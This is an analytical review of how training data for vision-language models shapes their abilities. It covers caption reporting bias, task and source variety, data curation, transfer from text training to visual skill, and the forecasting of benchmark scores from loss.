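Developers already act on several of these ideas at once. The Qwen3-VL team had a model rewrite web captions in more detail. Giving the model the original text can preserve names that are not visible in the image. The team also added examples of sparsely covered kinds of image and kept VQA data in the mixture. The *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) describes later training stages in which the share of captions falls and the shares of reasoning tasks and knowledge-intensive data grow. Because developers change detail, coverage and tasks together, the success of their models can't show which matters most.

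## Evidence for and against supervision variety

Zou and colleagues treat task diversity as a single property, but training data can vary in question format, in the skills the questions require, and in the sources of the images and text.

Suppose a photograph of five mugs and a laptop on a kitchen table has the caption "Mugs and a laptop on a kitchen table." A developer could turn this into a yes-or-no question about the laptop or a multiple-choice question about the room. Both are new formats, but the questions can be answered from the caption. Answering how many mugs there are requires a new skill, counting, and the caption doesn't give the number. If every number from two to nine seemed equally likely beforehand, the answer "five" provides three bits of information. A new source would be a different kind of material, such as a video or a scanned invoice.

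A photograph can show five mugs even if its caption doesn't give the number. A model trained only to predict text gets no training signal to count them unless some of the text depends on how many there are. So whether adding captions can replace adding new kinds of question depends on what the captions leave out.

### What people leave out of captions

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, argue that captions suffer from reporting bias, because people rarely state what seems obvious or unimportant. They base this on the philosopher Paul Grice's view that speakers try to say as much as the listener needs and no more. People write "a cat and a dog" without saying which is on the left, and "a group of cats" without counting them. They don't mention that a picture contains no parrots, or that a ball in the air will later fall.

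The team searched four training sets for words connected with position, number, absence and time. For each skill and each training set, they then checked 100 of the matches by hand to see whether the text really described something of that kind in the image. These are the estimated shares of texts that did:

| Training set | Position | Number | Absence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B (captions from the web) | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
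| COCO (captions by paid annotators) | 3.7% | 10.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (much of it written by GPT-4) | 4.7% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Molmo (includes long descriptions by annotators) | 2.2% | 16.8% | 3.2% | 0.3% |

The true shares are probably higher, because the search counted only "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of" for position, and only "not" and its contraction for absence. It missed words such as "behind" and "without". Even 0.1% of 2 billion captions is about 2 million. If the share stays constant, ten times as many captions contain ten times as many examples, so rarity alone doesn't prove that scale can't help.

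The evidence from scaling is more direct. Kamath and colleagues tested 32 versions of CLIP, trained on 80 million to 2 billion image-text pairs. More compute did not reduce errors on position or time. The error rate on absence stayed near 87%, which is worse than guessing, because CLIP ignores the word "not" and picks a caption that names something visible. Counting improved, but so slowly that matching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more compute.

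CLIP's training method partly explains its poor results. The model only has to pick the right caption from a batch, and recognizing the main objects is usually enough to do that. A model that writes text has to predict every word, including "left". Such models did much better in the same tests. LLaVA-1.5 scored 37.6% on position with 7 billion parameters and 61.7% with 13 billion, so a larger model helped here. Qwen2-VL, with 7 billion parameters, scored 98.3% on position and 85.8% on counting, but only 56.1% on absence. All of the tested models date from 2024 or earlier. Qwen2-VL's training data are not public, so its success could come from scale or from data chosen to teach these skills.

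A wider range of sources doesn't help if they all leave out the same things. When another team added captions translated from other languages to CLIP's training data, the model scored lower on position, number and time than the English-only model did. Its score on absence rose from 11.5% to 15.5%, still below the 25% expected from guessing.

### Asking for the missing facts

An obvious reply is that developers can ask for captions that include these facts. Kamath and colleagues tested this by having people describe the same 100 COCO images under four sets of instructions. For half of the images, they also collected captions of at least 50 words under the original COCO instructions. The table gives the share of captions that contained each kind of fact:

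| Instructions | Position | Number | Absence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, at least 8 words | 8% | 23% | 2% | 2% |
| COCO, at least 50 words | 20% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 17% | 38% | 3% | 0% |
| PixMo (used for Molmo) | 21% | 43% | 12% | 1% |
| Asking for all four | 14% | 39% | 52% | 44% |

The reply is therefore correct, but only if the developer knows what to ask for. Requests for numbers and positions produced hardly any statements about time, and longer captions added only more of what people already tend to mention. This is a problem for Zou and colleagues' density score, which would rate the longer captions as richer in knowledge. Their contrast between captions and questions is also less clear, since an instruction to mention the number of mugs has the same effect as asking how many there are.

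Captions written by a model also need checking. A search found number words in 12.4% of the LLaVA-1.5 texts, but only about half of these contained a genuine count of something in the image. In many of the others, GPT-4 had got the number wrong.

To test whether adding the missing facts improves a model, Kamath and colleagues finetuned LLaVA-1.5 on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after finetuning on the same amount of ordinary data. The 3.7-point difference is about 19 of the 507 test questions. The added examples came from TallyQA, a collection of counting questions, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the value of VQA data that demand a new skill than for the value of better captions.

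### Mixing data from different sources

In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong and colleagues trained models on 20 billion tokens of VQA data plus 80 billion tokens of either plain text, video without text, or captioned images from the web. All three mixtures gave higher accuracy on visual questions than 100 billion tokens of VQA data alone.

The team found the same pattern in robot navigation, where a model has to predict what the camera will see after a movement. Training on 50 billion tokens of navigation data and 50 billion of other data worked better than training on 100 billion tokens of navigation data alone, and video helped most. With a fixed total of 200 billion tokens, raising the share of navigation data above 1% hardly improved the results.

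These results support variety of sources but not a wider range of question formats, because video without text contains no questions. They are also consistent with Zou and colleagues' view that more VQA data often add little.

However, the comparison put VQA data at a disadvantage because Tong and colleagues trained their models from scratch. A model that saw only VQA data had to learn language from the questions and answers. A developer who starts from a pretrained language model would probably gain less from adding plain text.

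Repetition may also have contributed. If the VQA tokens came from Cambrian-7M, the roughly 7 million examples the team used for finetuning, then at 450 tokens per example, 100 billion tokens would mean about 30 passes through the set. Almost any fresh data might then have done better, since repeated images quickly lost their value in Khandelwal and colleagues' runs.

### More finetuning data and more tasks

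More finetuning data of the same kind do help, but with small returns. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Law for Multimodal Large Language Model Supervised Fine-Tuning*, built 60 vision-language models with 50 million to 8 billion parameters and tested 1,560 checkpoints. They finetuned all of them on LLaVA-OneVision, a mixed collection of 3.7 million examples. For backbones that others had already trained, they fitted this formula:

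P = F × P_base − G/N^δ − H/D^ζ

P is the score on visual benchmarks, P_base combines the backbone's scores on text-only tests, N is the model size and D is the amount of finetuning data. The team concludes that the backbone's ability matters most, followed by the amount of finetuning data. Model size adds little beyond its effect on the backbone's scores.

The fitted exponents are small and uncertain. The paper's table gives ζ as 0.035, so ten times the data would remove 8% of the data penalty, but its text gives 0.0995, which would mean 20%. With either value of δ, ten times the size would remove less than 1% of the size penalty.

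Zhang and colleagues also conclude that reading text in images depends especially on finetuning data, because the coefficient H is largest for that task. The constants in their table don't support that ranking, since the gain from more data also depends on ζ. With those constants, going from 1 to 10 billion tokens would add 4 to 7 points for reading text and 5 to 19 for general knowledge, depending on whether D counts single tokens or billions.

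In a separate series, the team trained the backbones from scratch. At every size except the largest (7 billion parameters), visual scores eventually fell as finetuning continued. The team's formulas cannot represent this decline because they only allow performance to improve with more data. The study varied the amount of data but not the kinds of task, so it doesn't show whether new tasks would have prevented the decline.

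Tu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *MLAN*, did vary the number of tasks. They finetuned models on a fixed total of 186,000 examples, drawn from over 1,600 text tasks and 187 visual ones, with text making up 75% of the examples. For a backbone with 3 billion parameters, they then removed some of the tasks and filled the gap with more examples of the rest:

| Tasks kept | Average on text tests | Average on visual tests |
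|---|---|---|
| 100% | 64.5 | 59.1 |
| 75% | 65.7 | 55.7 |
| 50% | 66.0 | 55.7 |
| 25% | 66.4 | 56.8 |

Visual performance was best with all the tasks, but removing a quarter of them lowered it by 3.4 points, while removing three quarters lowered it by only 2.3. If the number of tasks mattered in itself, removing more of them should have lowered performance more. A few particular tasks may have taught the model something it needed for the tests, or part of the difference may be chance.

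The same study shows how much finetuning can raise visual scores without adding visual information. Before finetuning, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 42.6 on the visual tests, and on two of them it answered every question the same way, always yes or always no. Finetuning on text tasks alone raised the average to 47.0. Since these tasks contained no images, the model must have learned to make better use of what it could already see or knew. Finetuning on visual tasks alone raised the average to 57.6, so text tasks were not a full substitute. With an 8-billion-parameter backbone, the gap between the two kinds of finetuning was only about 2 points.

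### When training on one skill helps another

Training on a new task can also improve skills that the task doesn't directly target. Sachdeva, Uppal and colleagues, in *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models*, finetuned Qwen2.5-VL models on one visual task at a time and tested each model on all 13 tasks, using four random seeds. The tasks included counting, judging which of two points is closer, and solving jigsaws.

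They measured transfer as the share of the remaining gap that finetuning closes:

transfer = (score after − score before) / (highest possible score − score before)

If the highest possible score is 95%, a rise from 90% to 93% closes 60% of the gap, while a rise from 40% to 50% closes only 18%. A negative value means training on one task made the model worse at another.

In the model with 32 billion parameters, nine tasks, including counting, depth, spatial relations and jigsaws, formed a group in which training on any one improved all the others. Another four, including object localisation and detecting faked images, all harmed one another. In the models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, the largest mutually helpful groups had only three or four tasks. Helpful transfer grew with model size, while harmful transfer showed no consistent trend.

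All 13 tasks used multiple-choice questions. If finetuning had mainly taught the models that format, every task should have helped every other. Instead, some tasks helped each other and some did harm, which suggests that the skills each task teaches matter. A developer who only counts tasks would miss this, because the count doesn't show whether the tasks help or harm one another.

Sachdeva and colleagues also used their measurements to choose training data for four target tasks on the 7-billion-parameter model. Mixtures of the most helpful related tasks always did better than random mixtures. For jigsaws and object localisation, they even did better than training on the target task itself. The team calls this a preliminary result.

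### Choosing data instead of adding more

*DICS* (Hong, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Alibaba and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, supports a more limited conclusion than a news article about it suggested. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 科技行者 reported in *给AI训练数据做一次“体检”* ("A check-up for AI training data") that, in the study, a model trained on a quarter of its data had beaten one trained on all of it. The article suggested that the other three quarters might be holding models back.

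Hong and colleagues score each training example in two ways. One score compares the model's loss on the answer with and without the image, and is high if the image makes the answer much easier to predict. The other is high if the answer helps reconstruct the question. An example's final score is the lower of the two. To select a quarter of the data, the team takes the higher-scoring half and picks examples from it that differ from each other as much as possible.

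They tested the method on LLaVA-1.5's set of 665,000 examples. The table gives the average result on 12 benchmark scores, relative to training on the full set:

| Data used | Relative score |
|---|---|
| Full set | 100.0% |
| Random quarter | 96.7% |
| Quarter chosen only for diversity | 97.0% |
| Quarter chosen with the image score but not the answer score | 101.0% |
| Quarter chosen with the complete method | 101.4% |

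Choosing examples for diversity was hardly better than choosing at random. Nearly all the improvement came from preferring questions the model could not answer well without the image.

The discarded examples seem to have been mostly redundant rather than harmful. The best result, 103.2%, came from keeping half of the data. With two other models, Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-13B, training on even a random quarter of the data worked as well as training on all of it. Scoring the examples took about 12 hours, so the whole procedure was only about an hour faster than training on everything.

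The article's other figure, 94.5% of an official model's performance with less than a quarter of its data, comes from a different experiment. Hong and colleagues collected 6 million examples themselves and kept 85% of them, or 5.1 million. The official InternVL3-8B used 21.7 million and performed clearly better, so this comparison is not evidence that the larger set was wasteful.

*20/20 Vision Language Models* (DatologyAI, 2026) reports a larger gain, though the company sells data curation and so has an interest in the result. The company trained each model on 25 billion tokens, using either an open collection of 10 million examples or a curated version of it. Curation raised the average score of a model with 2 billion parameters by 11.7 points on 20 public benchmarks. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on the curated data scored 61.9%, compared with 54.7% for a model with 4 billion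 parameters trained on the uncurated data.

Much of the improvement came from grounding, locating a described object in an image. On the company's own set of tests, the grounding score rose by 57.1 points, while the counting score rose by 2.5. Excluding the grounding score lowers the average gain on these tests from 11.3 points to 5.6.

The uncurated model placed the centre of its box inside the right region about 70% of the time but drew an accurate box in only 15% of cases. After curation, these figures rose to 91% and 70%, so the model got better at finding objects and improved even more at outlining them precisely.

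On nine benchmarks that DatologyAI had not used to shape the data, the average score rose by 7.2 points, so the benefit was not limited to the targeted tests. But the company removed duplicates, filtered out poor examples, changed the mixture and added synthetic data, some of it written for particular skills. Because it combined these steps, the overall gain doesn't show how much variety contributed.

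### Reinforcement learning on many visual tasks

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and receives a reward when a program verifies its answer. *Trace* (Alam, 2026) presents a generator for 1,000 visual tasks in 11 domains. Training on 64,000 of its problems raised the average score on 24 outside benchmarks by 3.5 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 4.1 points for a 7-billion-parameter model. These figures compare each model before and after training, so they don't show whether 100 tasks would have worked as well.

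*Vero* (2026) gives a reason why the range of tasks should matter. Science and mathematics problems led models to recheck earlier steps, while localisation tasks led them to search the image directly. Habits learned from training on one category alone transferred poorly. Training a 9-billion-parameter model on all categories together improved its results on 25 of 30 benchmarks, by 2.9 points on average.

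Training with a reward that only marks answers right or wrong can't add many new facts, because each attempt provides at most one bit of information. A hundred attempts at each of Alam's 64,000 problems would provide at most 6.4 million bits. A 3-billion-parameter model could store about a thousand times as much at the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured. The gains must therefore come mainly from better procedures, which take far less information to specify than a large collection of facts.

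Those procedures need not involve looking at the image. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, note that reinforcement learning can raise visual benchmark scores even when the model gets no visual information during training. They therefore designed problems that a model can solve only by using the image. After training on these problems, the model's accuracy at finding a target in crowded scenes rose from 42.5% to 87.5%, and it also improved on question types it had not trained on. When they replaced the training images with plain grey ones, almost all of the gain disappeared.

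### When a new task adds knowledge

A new question adds knowledge about an image if its answer depends on the image and does not follow from the text the model already gets with it. Hong and colleagues' image score measures the first condition. A developer could check the second in a similar way, by giving a model the caption and comparing its loss on the answer with and without the image. Adding the image would barely change the loss for the question about the laptop but would change it a lot for the number of mugs.

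By this test, the questions that Zou and colleagues rebuilt from captions could not add knowledge, whatever their format, but their original VQA data could. New sources also add knowledge if they show or describe things missing from the existing data.

Questions that fail the test can still raise benchmark scores, because they teach a model how to answer or how to use what it has already learned. These gains probably stop early, as they did in text models, because a model doesn't have to relearn the multiple-choice format for every subject.

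Teaching a model new visual skills could keep adding to its knowledge for longer, because captions leave out so much of what images show. But none of these experiments measured the benefit of additional visual skills at several data budgets, so we don't know whether the added skills would make the loss fall faster with scale or only lower it by a fixed proportion.

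## How much visual ability comes from text training

A scaling law that counts only multimodal tokens leaves out the text used to train the language backbone. In the Qwen models, that text far exceeds the multimodal data. If much of a model's visual ability comes from the text, the law is missing the main input, and its forecasts will fail when a developer changes the backbone.

### Which text prepares a model for images

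Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, varied the text and kept the visual training the same. They trained over 100 language models from scratch, by default with 3 billion parameters and 30 billion tokens. They then attached the same vision encoder to each and trained it on the same million captions and 3.5 million instruction examples. They tested the results on 16 benchmarks in four groups:

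- General: everyday perception and common sense
- Knowledge: science, mathematics and university subjects
- OCR & Chart: reading text and charts in images
- Vision-Centric: counting, depth and spatial relations

Sixteen of the language models were each trained on a single kind of text. Those trained on code, mathematics, academic writing, arts or food did best on the Vision-Centric tests, all scoring above 42%. Training on ordinary web pages gave the best General and OCR & Chart scores.

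The team then had a language model label passages as reasoning (code, mathematics or science) or as descriptions of the visual world. Visual scores kept improving until reasoning text made up about 75% of the training data. Descriptions of the visual world helped at first but soon added little. In a finer search over 30 mixtures, the best had about 60% reasoning and 15% visual description, with an average visual score of 32.7%. But the scores were close, and the team used only one random seed. A mixture with 70% reasoning scored 32.6%, and the worst of the 30 scored 30.7%.

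To see whether visual ability is a single skill, they compared how 105 of their models ranked on the four groups of tests. The correlation was 0.37 between rankings on General and OCR & Chart, and 0.33 between rankings on Knowledge and Vision-Centric. Correlations between a group in one pair and a group in the other were close to zero or slightly negative. The team concluded that text gives a model at least two separate foundations, one for perception and one for reasoning.

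These correlations only weakly support that conclusion. A correlation of 0.37 means that one ranking accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the other. One of the team's reference models also scored just 25.8% on the Knowledge tests, close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so much of the variation in those scores may be noise.

Two other experiments better support the split between reasoning and perception. Across three vision encoders, more reasoning text improved the reasoning-heavy scores in nearly the same way, while the perception scores followed no common pattern. Removing perception examples from the visual training data lowered General and OCR & Chart scores most, while removing reasoning examples had small effects on all scores. This removal comparison is uneven because the data contained 1.8 million perception examples and only 0.6 million reasoning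 examples.

The team also asked the models to explain their answers and had another language model judge the explanations. As the share of code reasoning in the text rose from 0% to 100%, the share of sound explanations roughly doubled, from 4.5% to 9.5%, while the average length of an explanation grew more than sixfold, from 8 to 53 words.

The largest test doesn't fit the theory well. It compared two models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on 1 trillion tokens, one with 33% reasoning text and the other with 52%. The second had a higher average visual score (38.6% compared with 37.3%), but about 80% of that gain came from the General and OCR & Chart tests. If reasoning text mainly built visual reasoning, the Knowledge and Vision-Centric scores should have gained most. The second model was also better at predicting text, so it may have scored higher because it was a better language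 model overall.

### More text with the same images

In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of text used in pretraining. They trained models with 2.3 billion parameters from scratch, each on 50 billion tokens of visual data plus 0, 12.5, 33, 75 or 200 billion tokens of web text. After the same finetuning on visual questions, scores in all four groups of questions rose with each increase in text. The Knowledge and OCR & Chart groups had the largest relative gains. The pattern was the same with three other ways of representing images.

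This experiment probably overstates what more text would do for an existing backbone. The model without web text had to learn language from captions and finetuning examples, and the model with the most text trained on five times as many tokens in total.

Another set of runs kept the total at 1 trillion tokens, so adding text meant removing visual data. Half of the visual data was for describing images and half for generating them. Raising the share of text from 10% to 70% increased the average visual score from 32.7% to 38.1%, although the tokens for describing images fell from 450 to 150 billion. At 90% text, the average fell back to 35.8%. Perception suffered sooner as images became scarce, with General losing 4.4 points and OCR & Chart 3.8 in this last step, while Knowledge and Vision-Centric lost no more than 0.5.

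Text may have helped in these runs partly because new images were scarce. The team had about 350 million captioned images. At 256 tokens per image, the run with 10% text would have gone through them up to ten times, and the run with 70% text about three times. In Khandelwal and colleagues' models, repeated images quickly lost their value.

The two studies provide three comparisons of which visual skills gain from text, in percentage points:

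| Change in training | General | Knowledge | OCR & Chart | Vision-Centric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% reasoning text instead of 33% (7 billion parameters) | +2.7 | +0.7 | +2.1 | +0.3 |
| 70% text instead of 10% (2.3 billion parameters) | +10.2 | +5.4 | +2.3 | +3.7 |
| 70% text instead of 50%, with less image generation (13.5 billion parameters) | +2.1 | +1.2 | +2.1 | +1.2 |

General scores rose at least as much as those of any other group in every row. This counts against the view that a backbone mainly supplies facts for knowledge questions. The smaller differences are weak evidence, however, because General scores sometimes moved by more than 2 points between neighbouring mixtures.

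Training on images helps text ability much less than training on text helps visual ability. Wu and colleagues' models had nearly the same average score on 15 text benchmarks whether they were trained with images or with padding.

Experiments with artificial data suggest that some of the benefit of text does not come from knowledge. The 2026 team trained models on images together with text in which every word was a single letter repeated a few times. This text contains no facts, but it lowered the image-generation loss more than real web text did. The effect depended on the architecture, with the loss falling by 0.017 when text and images had separate feed-forward layers and rising by 0.054 when they shared all parameters. This agrees with Tong and colleagues' finding that text and images compete for shared parameters.

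The team also used computer-generated scenes of simple objects to test whether a concept learned in one visual task carries over to another. They removed a concept, such as yellow, either from the image-generation data or from the captions and questions used to teach image understanding. Models that had learned a colour or shape in only one task could not use it in the other. Spatial relations, size and number partly carried over from understanding to generation, but only number carried over in the other direction, and only slightly.

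These tests show that a model can learn a concept in one task without being able to use it in another, though they don't measure transfer from text to vision. Models that had learned to draw a colour or shape still needed less finetuning to recognise it. Knowledge from text may likewise become useful for images only after some visual training.

### When images come late

The 2026 team uses the term "vision laziness" for a model's reliance on language habits when developers introduce images late in training. A model with long text training can answer "yellow" when asked the colour of a banana in a photograph, without using the image. That answer will usually be right, so training puts little pressure on the model to use the image.

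To look for this inside the models, the team started from language models trained on 0 to 800 billion text tokens and trained each on another 200 billion tokens, half text and half visual data. The image-processing layers always started from random weights. Models with more earlier text training had weaker activity in those layers, and their text tokens directed less of their attention to the image. Weaker activity does not necessarily mean worse vision, and the team reports no visual test scores for these runs.

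They do report scores for a series in which images arrived after 0 to 800 billion of 1 trillion tokens. Nearly all visual scores fell with the delay, but the amount of visual data also fell, from 500 to 100 billion tokens. A fairer comparison used models with 13.5 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens with the same total amount of visual data:

| Images introduced | General | Knowledge | OCR & Chart | Vision-Centric | Average |
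|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 51.5 | 38.9 | 25.2 | 50.1 | 41.4 |
| After 60% of training | 49.9 | 37.0 | 26.2 | 49.5 | 40.7 |

The delay lowered the average score by only 0.8 points. The Knowledge score fell most, though language habits should help there, and the OCR & Chart score rose, though a model can hardly answer those questions without reading the image. Vision laziness predicts the opposite pattern. The internal changes may be real, but they don't seem to explain the difference in scores.

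### Predicting visual scores from text scores

If the backbone matters this much, its text scores should predict how well a vision-language model will do. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Transfers from Text to Vision?*, tested this with over 150 vision-language models built on 34 backbones from seven families. They used the same vision encoder and training recipe throughout and fitted this formula:

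P = A × S + (B₀ − Bₘ × S) × ln D + P₀

P is the average accuracy on 35 visual benchmarks, D is the amount of multimodal training data in billions of tokens, and S is the backbone's text ability. S is a weighted sum of three numbers that summarize the scores on 40 text benchmarks and keep over 95% of the variation between models. The weights are chosen to make the formula fit. The constant A measures how much text ability carries over to visual tests. B₀ measures the gain from multimodal data, and Bₘ makes that gain smaller for stronger backbones.

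The formula fitted 32 backbones with an average error of 1.3 percentage points. It then predicted the scores of two much larger models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-72B, with errors of 2.1 and 0.4 points. Parameter count is a poor substitute for S. Llama-3.2-3B and Falcon3-3B are almost the same size, but their text training differed and so did their multimodal loss curves. Across these two families, using S instead of parameter count cut the average error in predicting the loss from 0.038 to 0.009.

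In these experiments, the backbone mattered much more than the amount of multimodal data. With the constants for base models and 12.5 billion multimodal tokens, the weakest and strongest backbones of up to 8 billion parameters differ by about 14 points. Ten times as much multimodal data adds about 4 points. Zhang and colleagues also found that the backbone's ability mattered most. But both results come from finetuning existing backbones on far less data than the trillions of tokens used to train Qwen's recent vision-language models.

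The results also differ by type of test. These are the fitted values of A and the gains they imply for an average backbone:

| Visual tests | Transfer from text (A) | Gain from ten times the multimodal data |
|---|---|---|
| General questions | 0.322 | 3.5 points |
| Following instructions and avoiding invented details | 0.245 | 1.7 points |
| Documents, charts and tables | 0.228 | 6.0 points |
| Science and mathematics | 0.212 | 3.8 points |

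General questions again benefit most from text ability, and document reading depends most on multimodal data. Science and mathematics have the lowest transfer, which is surprising if text mainly contributes knowledge and reasoning.

The formula has at least two weaknesses. When Li and colleagues fitted it to each family separately, A ranged from 0.25 for Qwen3 to 0.36 for Llama, so the same improvement in text ability added almost 50% more to the score for Llama than for Qwen3. For the instruction-following group, the constants imply that more data lowers the score once S exceeds about 0.32. Both 72-billion-parameter models have an S above 0.6, so the formula can't be trusted for strong backbones on these tests.

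Eleven of the 40 text benchmarks also had negative coefficients, so a higher score on one of them went with a lower predicted visual score. Li and colleagues suspect that developers had tuned some models for those tests. But only six benchmarks stayed negative in at least five of six refits, and the most negative one, a test of Boolean logic, had a slightly positive average. All 40 coefficients depend on just three fitted weights, so they can't show the effect of any single text skill.

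The correlation doesn't prove that text ability causes visual ability, since a developer who trains a better language model may improve many things at once. Both Han teams ran controlled experiments, which are better evidence of cause. Li and colleagues also used only late-fusion models and one vision encoder, so they can't compare the backbone's contribution with the encoder's.

### Questions that need no image

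Benchmark scores exaggerate how much text training contributes to vision if models can answer the questions without the image. *MMGist* (2026) tested models using only the questions from existing benchmarks. The models answered 66.7% correctly on AI2D, a test about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a test of university subjects. Both benchmarks belong to the Knowledge group in the two Han studies.

Suppose a model can answer 40% of the questions from text alone and half of the rest by using the image, for a score of 70%. If a better backbone lets it answer 50% from text alone, its score rises to 75%, although it is no better at using images.

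In 2025, Han and colleagues deliberately produced such a gain in their 7-billion-parameter models. Before the normal visual finetuning, they trained the models on the same kind of questions and answers with the images withheld. This raised the Knowledge score of the model with more reasoning text by 2.2 points and lowered its OCR & Chart score by 1.0. Shortcuts could therefore easily account for the Knowledge gain from the better text mixture, which was only 0.7 points.

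How well models score without images varies widely between benchmarks. On *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean test of expert knowledge, removing the images lowered Gemini-3-Flash's score from 45.2% to 20.4%. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models scored only 1% to 9% without images. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) shows that models may need only part of an image. On one set of yes-or-no questions, LLaVA scored 94% with the full image, 78% with three quarters of it blacked out, and 50% with no image, the same as guessing.

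A developer can try to remove the questions that need no image. The method in *MIRAGE* (2026) discards every question that any tested model answers correctly without the image. This also discards questions that need the image but that a model guessed correctly. If five models guessed independently on four-option questions, at least one would be right on 76% of them.

A test without images can also miss patterns that a model would learn from similar questions, such as a question template that usually has the same answer. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) therefore proposes training a predictor on part of a benchmark without its images and testing it on the rest.

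The most direct solution would be to test every model in a series with and without images and see whether more text training widens the gap between the two scores. Neither the Han teams nor Li and colleagues did this, so nobody knows how much of their Knowledge and General gains comes from better use of images.

However, shortcuts are a poor explanation for the gains in reading text and charts. Those scores rose when models were trained on more text, but fell when Han and colleagues trained models to answer without images. *Better Language Models Exhibit Higher Visual Alignment* connected frozen language models to image features and tested them on unfamiliar visual concepts. Models that were better at predicting text generalised better to the new concepts, and the test had no question text from which they could have guessed the answer.

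## From lower loss to better visual ability

Developers can predict a model's loss fairly well within the tested range, but a user wants to know whether the model can read an invoice or count the people in a photograph. These abilities may not improve smoothly even when the loss falls smoothly. The loss is an average over every word the model predicts, and few of those words depend on fine visual detail. Benchmark scores also have a floor set by guessing and a ceiling, so the same reduction in loss can add many points at one stage of training and almost none at another.

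### Words that don't depend on the image

Suppose a set of test captions contains 1,000 tokens, 20 of which are numbers a model can get right only by counting objects in the picture. Each number from two to nine is equally common, so guessing gives a loss of ln 8, or 2.08. The table compares a small model with two possible results of using ten times the compute.

| | Small model | Ten times the compute, still can't count | Ten times the compute, can count |
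|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the other 980 tokens | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Loss on the 20 numbers | 2.08 | 2.00 | 0.11 |
| Average loss | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.77 |
| Typical probability of the correct number | 12.5% | 13.5% | 90% |

In the middle column, the average loss has fallen by 10%, about what Shukor and colleagues' fits imply for ten times the compute, but the model is hardly better at counting. Learning to count would lower the average by only another 2%. Brown and colleagues' forecasts of caption loss were off by 1.9% on average, so a developer with a forecast that accurate couldn't tell which of the two larger models to expect.

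An average loss can also hide visual progress. *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) reports separate losses for text, images and captions in models that both read and generate images. With model size fixed, more multimodal training considerably lowered the image and caption losses but barely changed the text loss. The ranking of image tokenizers also depended on which loss was used to compare them.

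Measuring visual prediction on its own does not fully solve the problem. *UMM-JEPA* (2026) trains a model to predict an image's features at increasing resolution, and sorts 300 test items into three groups by prediction error. The model answered 69.6% of the questions correctly in the group with the smallest errors, 66.0% in the middle group and 63.3% in the group with the largest. With about 100 items per group, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 6 points.

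### From probabilities to scores

A multiple-choice benchmark scores only the answer the model ranks first. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 20% and a wrong one 30%, it gets no credit, and it still gets none when the correct answer reaches 25%. The score changes only when the correct answer becomes more likely than every wrong one. Over many questions, these jumps average out to an S-shaped curve.

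*Signal and Noise* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models, uses a common two-step method to describe this. It first applies the Chinchilla formula to the loss on a benchmark's correct answers, leaving out all other text. It then converts that loss, L, into a score:

score = b + a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

Here b is the floor, a is the distance from floor to ceiling, L₀ is the loss at the halfway point, and k sets how steep the curve is. The score rises as the loss falls, so k is negative. With a floor of 25%, a ceiling of 95%, L₀ = 1 and k = −8, the formula gives these scores:

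| Loss on the correct answers | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 26.3% | 30.8% | 46.7% | 73.3% | 89.2% | 93.7% |

Each step lowers the loss by 0.2, but the gain is about 5 points at either end and 27 in the middle. A developer whose models have reached only 26% and 31% can't reliably tell where the steep part will end.

The curve bends more for questions that take several steps. If a model gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all ten right 35% of the time. At 97% accuracy per step, it gets all ten right 74% of the time.

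### Formulas that predict benchmark scores

Researchers have had some success forecasting such curves for text models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) compared about 100 public models and found that several abilities follow a smooth S-curve, even though they seem to appear suddenly, and that smaller models are enough to predict the curve.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predict accuracy directly from the training budget, without using the loss. They found that, for a fixed number of tokens per parameter, the logarithm of accuracy follows a power law in the budget. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens, and used smaller runs to predict the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times the budget.

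Such forecasts work best for averages. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that performance averaged over many domains follows a smooth curve, while individual tasks scale in different ways. This variation is a particular problem for vision, because Han and colleagues' experiments suggest that different visual abilities may improve separately.

*Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, November 2026) is the broadest attempt so far. It models language and multimodal training together and predicts losses, evaluation metrics and parameter norms (a measure of how large the weights are) throughout training, while most scaling laws predict only the final loss.

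Their method has three parts. An ordinary scaling law describes where training runs of different sizes end up. Convex optimisation theory, which studies how quickly a procedure approaches the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function, helps describe how they get there. The third part, a collapse transformation, rescales the curves of different models so that they lie on top of one another. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics* (2025) had earlier found such a common curve for the loss and showed that lowering the learning rate during training makes the curves match more closely.

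Bu and colleagues tested their framework across architectures, optimisers, training settings, compute ranges and modalities. It worked for both kinds of model, which is further evidence that their curves have a common shape, though the exponents may differ. Fitting a finished curve is also easier than forecasting one. While scores on a benchmark are still near the floor, developers can learn little from them about the later rise, whatever formula they use.

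### Solving a question once and solving it reliably

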